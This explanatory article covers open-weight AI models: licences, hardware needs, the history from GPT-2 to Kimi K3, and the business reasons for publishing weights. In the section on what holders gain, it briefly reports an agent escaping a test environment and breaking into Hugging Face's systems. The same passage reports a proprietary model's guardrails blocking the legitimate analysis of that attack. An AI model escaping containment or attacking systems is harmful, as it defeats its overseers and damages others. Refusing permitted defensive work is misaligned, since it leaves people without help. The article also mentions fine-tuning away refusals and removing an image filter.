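# Open-weight AI models: why developers release them without being required to, and how the releases affect AI development

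## What does it mean to publish a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The best-known AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on closed models, which people use through a service while the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Other developers put the weights on a public website, as Google does with its Gemma models and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did on 27 July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to *AI openness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products build) on the market in 2025 were open-weight. Yet no law requires a company to publish weights, and a company that does so gives away the product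 of an expensive training run and cannot take it back.

### Weights and APIs

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers write the program that does this arithmetic and choose its architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers. But training sets the weights, which are the numbers the layers multiply by, by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to improve the model's predictions. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, says that weights "overlay the model architecture to produce an output from a given input".

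On disk, a model's weights are a very large file. Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, and the hosting company Northflank calculated before the release that they would take up at least 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual download at 1,560.94 gigabytes, in 96 pieces, which fits on a two-terabyte drive. The extra space is presumably taken up by the scaling factors that such a compact number format needs and by some parts that Moonshot stores more precisely.

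Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card offers the same model both as a download and through an API, which lets software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. API customers use Moonshot's copy of the model and pay $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot can log their requests, refuse them or close the account. Someone who has downloaded the 96 files runs the same model on other machines, and Moonshot learns nothing about how they use it.

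### From closed to open source

Developers can keep a model to themselves, publish everything about it, or choose one of several options in between. Nobody outside Anthropic could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for some time in 2026, when a US export-control order forced the company to take both fully offline, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Developers of the strongest American models usually offer access through an app or an API, as OpenAI does with GPT-6.2.

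With a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people it has approved or who have accepted its conditions. K3 went through such a stage when Moonshot gave the weights early to Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, so that its service would be ready on launch day. Since 27 July, K3 has been open-weight in the plain sense, and nobody needs approval to download it.

Open-source models go furthest, since their developers also publish the training code and either the data or a thorough account of it. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, are the standard example. Ai2 still releases models openly, and the Japanese site Local Model Watch reported in *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) that it released Olmicro, a family of small language models, on 1 December 2026.

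Many people call all downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative does not, and K3 shows why. Its definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To grant those freedoms, a developer has to publish three things:

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model;
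- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to the company's release-day statement, which the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 carried as *Kimi K3开放日*. But NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed", so the release fails any standard of openness that requires those details.

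Most open-weight models fail to meet the definition because they are released without their data and training code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mixtral lacked the data and training code even though Mistral had released it under a fully permissive licence.

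Some critics also find the definition too lax. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a developer who only describes the data has withheld the source. The Open Source Initiative replies that models aren't programmed the way the Linux kernel is, and that requiring all the data would rule out fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records. The Initiative seems right about the freedom to modify a model, while Schneier seems right about the freedom to study one. People who modify a finished model usually start from the weights and rarely go back to the training data, but understanding why a model behaves as it does requires the data, and a description is a poor substitute. James Landay, a director of Stanford's HAI institute, has people who want that understanding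 in mind when he calls weights on their own ["open distribution"].

### Licences

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences come from ordinary software. Both let anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the material for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices with it. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, chose Apache 2.0 for Inkling 2 Mini, a small model it released in November 2026. A business can therefore fine-tune that model or sell a product built on it without negotiating terms, as Faisal pointed out in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

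Some licences restrict how the weights can be used. The one in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository grants the usual rights but adds conditions for large firms. A company that sells others access to language models as a service, and whose group revenue has passed $20 million over any twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the display rule, and Willison gives Moonshot some credit for never calling the stricter K3 licence "open source". Google moved to a less restrictive licence in April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead of its own terms, according to The Next Web's *Google launches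 Gemma 4* (2026). Meta's Llama licences, from Llama 2 onwards, require firms with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta, and they forbid certain uses for everyone.

It is uncertain how far any of these licences bind users. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights at all and expects the courts to settle the question. A cloud company with lawyers and revenue will probably comply anyway, but an anonymous user who ignores a licence runs little risk.

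### What the holder gains and the developer loses

The clearest benefit of having a copy of the weights is privacy. An agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. It then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own infrastructure, which kept the sensitive data in-house, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. A private copy also keeps working when a service stops. Fable 5 customers had no such copy to fall back on when the export-control order came.

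Holders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A law firm might teach it the style of the firm's contracts, and someone else might train it to stop refusing requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they see the examples and can turn the job down. Memory is the main obstacle for someone working alone. Google describes the memory requirements for fine-tuning Gemma as "drastically higher" than for running it, though methods that train only a small set of extra weights reduce them.

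Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It needs only outputs, so it also works on closed models, but their developers can notice the large number of requests and block them.

Researchers who have the weights can also inspect the model. They can record what happens in each layer as it runs, or switch off one part and watch the effect, whereas many APIs return little more than text. They learn less from this than the word "open" suggests, because the 2.8 trillion numbers are unlabelled. Finally, anyone who has the files can pass them on, altered or not, as far as the licence allows.

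A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up some control over how others use the model. Moonshot's test notes give examples of the controls that closed developers keep. When Moonshot ran Claude Fable 5 on 80 in-house programming tasks, some of which touched on computer security, 13 triggered a fallback and the model refused one more. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 of the 80 ended in refusals under the company's "cyber guard". Such filters run on the developer's servers, separately from the model, so they are not included in a download. Refusals trained into the weights are included, though a holder can try to train them away. The developer also cannot stop someone from using a downloaded copy by banning their account.

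Whoever holds a copy of the weights also controls whether it is updated, whereas a closed developer that finds a fault can replace the model for everyone at once. K3 sometimes writes its calls to outside tools in a format that its own software doesn't expect. The *Kimi K3* guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can only advise users to check the output and retry. Moonshot could publish corrected weights, but each holder would decide whether to install them.

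### One file, from upload to private copies

A developer that publishes a model's weights completely loses the power to recall them. Until late July 2026, Kimi K3's 96 files, each about 16 gigabytes, existed only at Moonshot and at chosen partners such as Baseten. On 27 July, Moonshot uploaded them to Hugging Face, where developers were free to download, fine-tune and deploy the model, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Developers could use the files immediately because software for running K3 and training it further was ready the same day, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

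That day Willison counted seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. A firm named Umans was also running it. Umans had no agreement with Moonshot and no advance notice, only what its *Kimi K3 from day zero* calls "a public download". Hyperstack also downloaded a copy. Someone using the name Eco-Tech converted the weights for Huawei's Ascend chips and posted the result on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. A Hugging Face user cloned the whole repository for a version of the earlier Kimi K2, in an upload labelled *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*.

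If Moonshot then changed its mind, it could delete its Hugging Face page, and newcomers would have to look elsewhere for the file. Umans, Hyperstack and everyone else who had downloaded it would still have an exact copy that went on working. Moonshot could sue the holders it knows about, but it has no list of the others.

### Hardware

Someone who downloads a model's weights may still be unable to run it. The weights usually have to fit in fast memory, with some room left for the text being processed, so multiplying the number of weights by the bits per weight gives a good first estimate of the memory needed.

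Small models can run on personal computers. Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 12 billion weights, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, as Riethmüller reported in *Google*, a news item on the German site Heise. At 16 bits per weight it would take 24 gigabytes, so a 16-gigabyte laptop must be running a compressed version. The smallest Gemma 4 runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion weights, runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model writing a flight simulator during a flight.

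A model with a trillion weights needs a server. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the computing centre Discoverer, puts the compressed file for Moonshot's one-trillion-parameter model at 594 gigabytes. The model needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, forty times as much as the laptop has, and one machine with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips is enough. K3 needs at least eight of the newer GB300 chips, according to vLLM, or 32 H200s in the setup that NVIDIA's *kimi k3* guide describes. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but this reduces computation and not memory, because the next token may use different weights.

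Hardware on this scale can also be rented. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day. A determined individual could afford to run it for an afternoon, but only companies and well-funded universities could afford to run it round the clock.

### No mandate, in two senses

No law requires developers to publish a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, and Moonshot could legally have done the same with K3.

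For most of the history of open-weight releases, no law required developers to get approval before publishing a model. A company or a student could upload a trained model much like any other file. Governments have begun to question this freedom. By August 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the US administration was requiring advance notice of new models and considering whether to extend its scrutiny to Chinese open models.

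## How did open-weight releases grow from GPT-2 to trillion-parameter models?

OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in four steps during 2019 because it worried about misuse. The full model had 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has nearly 1,900 times as many. Between those releases, companies replaced research groups as the main publishers of large models, and Chinese companies then overtook American ones.

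| Weights out | Model | Developer | Country | Size (billions of weights) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | US | 1.5 | modified MIT |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | international | 20 | Apache 2.0 |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | France-led | 176 | RAIL (bans some uses) |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion | LMU Munich, Runway, Stability AI | Germany, US, UK | about 1 | RAIL (bans some uses) |
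| Feb 2023 | LLaMA | Meta | US | 65 | research only |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | US | 70 | Meta's own |
| Sep 2023 | Mistral 7B | Mistral | France | 7 | Apache 2.0 |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | US | 405 | Meta's own |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | 671 | MIT |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | China | 1,000 | modified MIT |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | 117 | Apache 2.0 |
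| Dec 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | France | 675 | Apache 2.0 |
| 16 Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China | 753 | MIT |
| 27 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 2,800 | Moonshot's own |
| 10 Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Meta | US | 30 | Apache 2.0 |
| late Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 753 | Z.ai's own |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | about 1,000 | – |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | US | – | – |

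The sizes overstate the growth somewhat. GPT-2, BLOOM and the Llama models in the table are dense, so they use every weight for every token. The Chinese models, gpt-oss and Mistral Large 3 are mixtures of experts, in which much of the model is divided into sub-networks called experts and only a few of these run for each token. K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and uses 104 billion weights per token in all. Llama 3.1 therefore does about four times as much arithmetic per token as K3, although it is two years older and has a seventh of the weights.

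### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then still a nonprofit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In the announcement, it said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI also said it wasn't sure the limited release was the right decision and called it an experiment.

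A staged release gives access in steps, so people can study each version before a stronger one comes out. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with a few outside research groups. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2.

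This is weak support for staged release. Two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained their own 1.5-billion-weight copy, using cloud computing worth about $50,000, and put it online in August. Anyone could therefore get a full-sized model of this kind for more than two months, and little seems to have come of it. The danger may have been small, or the people who might have exploited the model may have been slow, but either way it is hard to credit the delay with preventing anything. Many researchers had objected from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the risk, and that outsiders couldn't check its claims about a model they couldn't run.

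In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It sold access to the model through an API and didn't publish any of the weights.

### Volunteers and public supercomputers

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019, but he decided against publishing the result after talking to OpenAI. In July 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. They assembled and published the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They then trained a series of models on it, with 2.7 billion weights in March 2021, 6 billion that June and 20 billion in February 2022. All came with permissive licences and the training code.

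The volunteers depended on donated computing, first from Google and then from the cloud company CoreWeave. Their largest model had about a ninth of GPT-3's weights, and a shortage of chips was probably the main reason it wasn't larger. Meta matched GPT-3's size in May 2022 with OPT-175B, the largest of its OPT models, but gave it only to researchers who applied.

Public money then paid for a model of the same size that anyone could download. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a year-long project of more than a thousand researchers. The French state gave the project time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips ran for about three and a half months. In July 2022 BigScience published BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and can write in 46 human languages. Its licence, a "responsible AI licence" or RAIL, allows commercial use but forbids certain uses, such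 as giving medical advice. Anyone who distributes a modified version has to impose the same bans.

No academic or volunteer project since BLOOM seems to have published the largest open model of its day. In September 2025, a group of Swiss institutions released Apertus, a fully open model whose larger version had 70 billion weights. Moonshot had published a model with a trillion weights two months earlier. Academic and volunteer projects are still among the few that publish their training data.

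Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway designed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI, a London start-up, paid for the computing. They published the weights on 22 August 2022 under another RAIL licence. At that time OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, had a waiting list, and its filters ran on OpenAI's servers. Stable Diffusion could run on a gaming PC, and users could switch off its nudity filter by editing the code. Within weeks, users had built the model into drawing programs and fine-tuned it to imitate particular artists. OpenAI dropped its waiting list at the end of September, though it is unclear how much the competition influenced that decision.

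### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta had trained these fairly small models on far more text than usual, and the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta ran. Meta sent the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

This arrangement lasted about a week. By 3 March somebody had posted the LLaMA weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets users pass files directly between their computers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried copies and kept approving researchers. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks.

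By then hobbyists were building on LLaMA faster than takedown requests could stop them. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford group presented Alpaca, an early case of distillation. The group had collected 52,000 examples of instructions and answers from an OpenAI model and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in total. Meta had intended the weights for researchers like those at Stanford, so Alpaca didn't depend on the leak, but the leak let people without that access copy the method.

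Four months after the leak, Meta dropped the research-only rule with Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023 in sizes up to 70 billion weights. The licence allowed commercial use by everyone except the very largest platforms, and thousands of fine-tuned versions followed. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1, which had up to 405 billion weights, and relaxed the licence further so that developers could use the model's outputs to train other models, provided they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight model on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, over forty times as many as BigScience used for BLOOM, and each chip was considerably faster. Universities and volunteers had no access to comparable hardware.

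Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, scientists who had worked on LLaMA, left Meta to found Mistral in Paris with Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind. In September 2023 the company published its first model, Mistral 7B, under Apache 2.0 by posting an unexplained torrent link on X. It released Mixtral under the same licence in December. Mistral then restricted its best models, offering Mistral Large only as a service in February 2024 and publishing the weights of Large 2 that July under a licence for research and non-commercial use. In December 2025 it returned to Apache 2.0 for its top model, Large 3, which has 675 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at a time, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

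### DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese lead

Chinese companies had been publishing weights for some time before they drew much attention elsewhere. The online retailer Alibaba began publishing its Qwen models in 2023, and DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained to reason at length before answering. People who ran R1 could read all of its reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden from users of o1, a similar model it introduced four months earlier.

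DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil it. It also published six smaller models that it had distilled by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, so the Chinese release included models built on Meta's weights. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart within a week. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips.

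Other Chinese developers followed quickly. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued for closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models at the end of June. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token, according to its model card. Later that month Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights. Meta had disappointed many developers in April with Llama 4, and it held back the largest version, which was to have had about two trillion weights.

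OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model has 117 billion weights and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs about 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, its strongest model at the time, without releasing its weights.

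In June 2026, less than two years after Llama 3.1, Chinese companies held the top four places among open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led with 51 points, followed by MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 44 each and Kimi K2.6 with 43 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The ranking is a rough measure because it combines several tests into one number.

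### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai doubled the size of its models in February 2026, when GLM-5 replaced the 355-billion-weight design. GLM-5.2 kept the new size, which Z.ai's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists as 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active. Other pages list 753 billion, which SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* explains is the total in the published files.

Accounts of GLM-5.2 give two release dates because Z.ai released it twice. According to Willison, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model from 13 June, and Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence on 16 June. Z.ai's release log, *New Released*, and the Hugging Face date in NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) also give 16 June.

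Moonshot also sold access before releasing the weights. According to SemiAnalysis, it launched Kimi K3 on its app and API on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, the day it then published them. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that K3 had 2.7 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4. Moonshot's own figure for K3 was 2.8 trillion. By either figure, K3 was by far the largest open-weight language model yet.

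GLM-5.3 is harder to date. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August, while Z.ai's release log lists it under 18 August. Nobody could download the model on either date. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had said that the weights would follow in two weeks, around 28 August, and used the time for safety evaluation.

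The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* (2026) shows that Z.ai created the repository on the morning of 25 August, and *GLM-5.3* by the Italian IT firm noze treats that day as the publication date. But a developer can create a private repository and make it public later, so the record shows only that the weights weren't there before then. They were public by 2 September, when noze counted 94,403 downloads. Z.ai most likely released them between 25 and 28 August.

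GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, so it is no larger. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model further on particular skills. Z.ai also changed the licence, which now requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $10 billion a year to pass a Z.ai security review before they use GLM-5.3 commercially. That threshold is 500 times the one in Moonshot's K3 licence, so the rule affects only a few very large firms. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 321 billion weights, under the standard MIT licence without this condition. Flash had nearly five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3 when noze checked.

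### American and European releases in 2026

Meta dropped its licence conditions while Moonshot and Z.ai were adding conditions to theirs. After Llama, Meta had reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang and at first appeared to be moving to closed models, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights for use on people's own machines. Glimmer is about a ninetieth the size of K3, which had come out two weeks earlier, and was distilled from Meta's larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" after the "janky" ones that came with Llama. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much more capable model.

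Mistral released Large 4 in October. The Next Web reported that it has a trillion weights, which would make it 50% larger than Large 3. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* page describes a mixture-of-experts model that accepts both text and images and can process a million tokens at once. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the company then began to retire Large 3 on 31 October, eleven months after releasing it.

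Amazon joined the American companies publishing open-weight models on 1 December 2026, when it released Ergo. It presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). By then, Moonshot had moved on to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

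## Why do companies publish weights that no law makes them publish?

Most companies that publish weights give up the fees they could have charged for the model and expect to gain in another way, such as through another product, a better reputation or a paid version of the same model. Amazon, for example, gave away Ergo but still charges for cloud computing, which many of Ergo's users will need.

### How a free model can raise other sales

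Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink, so that a lower price for one raises sales of the other. A model and the computing that runs it are complements, so a company that sells computing gains when models become cheap, even if it earns nothing from the models.

Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of AI work costs the customer a model fee plus $2 for computing, and that customers would buy 100 units if the work were free and 10 fewer for each dollar of the total price. With a model fee of $4, the total price is $6, so customers buy 40 units and the company selling the computing takes in $80. If someone publishes an equally good model and the fee disappears, the price falls to $2, customers buy 80 units and the computing company takes in $160.

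| Model fee | Total price | Units sold | Income from fees | Income from computing | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 40 | $160 | $80 | $240 |
| $3 | $5 | 50 | $150 | $100 | $250 |
| $0 | $2 | 80 | $0 | $160 | $160 |

As the last column shows, a company that collected both kinds of income would lose $80 by dropping the $4 fee, and would do best by charging $3. So giving a model away makes sense for a computing company only if the fees would mostly have gone to somebody else, or if competition was about to eliminate them anyway. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron family of models, fits this description well because it collects few model fees and sells chips to nearly everyone who runs large models. Amazon fits less well because its cloud service also sells access to closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

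The example also leaves out costs. If each unit of computing costs $1 to supply, the extra profit is $40, not $80, and the model has to cost less than that to train. Competitors reduce the gain further, because a company with a quarter of the computing market would get a quarter of the extra profit but pay the whole training bill. It would gain just as much from a model that someone else had published. Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money from Kimi K3 without having paid to train it. Apple is in the same position with Meta's largest open model of 2026. That model runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

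Sellers of computing can also raise the price above $2 when demand grows. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, raised its cloud and storage prices by up to 34% in spring 2026, DIGITIMES reported. Finally, a free model replaces a paid one only for customers who find it good enough.

Meta sells advertising, so it takes part in this market as a very large user of models, which it runs in its feeds, advertising tools and chat assistants. If outsiders adopt Meta's design, chipmakers and programmers have a reason to make that design cheaper to run, and no rival can charge Meta for access to a technology it depends on.

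### Adoption, trust and staff

A company whose model trails the best has trouble charging much for it, so it gives up little by making it free, and it gains users who would otherwise never have tried it. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that sceptics explained Meta's policy this way, saying the company had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the market for those ahead of it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) gives a similar account of Chinese developers, which won users abroad in 2023 and 2024 with models that were worse than the best American ones but open to varying degrees.

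Alibaba has probably gained the most users in this way. It counts more than 460 Qwen models, 3 billion downloads and 300,000 models that others have built from them, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times, but with 300,000 derived models, many developers have probably put work into Qwen and would find it inconvenient to switch.

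Publishing weights also helps a company reach customers who don't trust it with their data. A European bank that would never send its documents to a server in Beijing can run a Beijing company's model on its own machines. Reputation at home can matter too. Days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public Q&A that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss six months later.

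In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, that this makes a company attractive to them, and that secrecy would protect a technical lead only briefly. How much openness helps with hiring is hard to measure, and it doesn't always keep people. Qwen was one of the most prolific publishers of open models, but VentureBeat reported that its leader, Lin Junyang, stepped down in March 2026 and was the third senior person to leave the team that year.

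Outsiders' improvements are easier to see. Meta now lists llama.cpp among the programs that run its newest open model. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp for the first LLaMA, and Meta did not pay for the idea or for most of the work since.

In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), a filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Z.ai also calls the wide distribution that comes with open source a "prerequisite" for getting feedback from real tasks. That seems overstated. Private copies send nothing back, so most feedback must come from customers of Z.ai's online service, which doesn't require public weights. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, Z.ai offered it anonymously as "Ox-Alpha" on two platforms and processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days, according to the filing.

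### Selling a model that people can download

The filing also shows how a company can earn money from a model it gives away. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of Z.ai's revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) came from its online platform and API, which the free weights advertise. Most developers don't have a server with eight data-centre chips, and they would pay more to run the model themselves than to use Z.ai's service.

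So far this hasn't paid for the research. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, more than eight times its gross profit, and lost 2.07 billion yuan overall. Closed developers have also run large losses, so publishing weights isn't necessarily why Z.ai is unprofitable. But publishing does let other companies compete for the same customers. In March 2026, VentureBeat found Fireworks, Together and several other hosts selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, which the MIT licence let them do without paying Z.ai.

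Moonshot has tried to collect from such hosts through the K3 licence, which requires large ones to sign a separate agreement. It has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to Outlook Business's summary of a Reuters report. If a host charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would get up to $4.50 per million. The talks were at an early stage, and one open question was how to audit token counts, since the host runs the model and does the counting.

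Alibaba restricts some commercial use through a licence and also sells a more capable version. In August 2026 it published the weights of a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the first open-weight model from its top "Max" line. The published model handles only text and always reasons before it answers. Customers of the paid version, Qwen3.8-Max, can also submit images, switch off the reasoning and use built-in tools, according to Qwen's model card. eWeek reported that businesses selling access to the model, or an AI work assistant built on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in twelve months. Alibaba released a smaller Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

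The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model* compares this approach to "freemium" software, which is free for most people and paid for by a few heavy users. The comparison fits, except that Alibaba can't cut off a customer's access if they don't pay.

### Meta's changes of course

Mark Zuckerberg set out most of these motives in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, an open letter published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He wrote that Meta had suffered from Apple's control over what it could build for phones and didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI. He argued that for Llama to stay competitive, other companies had to adopt it and build tools and chips for it. He expected to lose little by sharing a model, because rivals would have similar ones anyway. He added that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because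 suppliers had then standardised on them. He also said that publishing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as AI approached superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark without publishing its weights. At first the model mainly powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners had API access, an arrangement Fortune (2026) called "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, again with closed weights but with an API for developers. Osmani, a software engineer who collected developers' reactions, found that many felt the change as a loss because Llama had been at the centre of the open-model scene.

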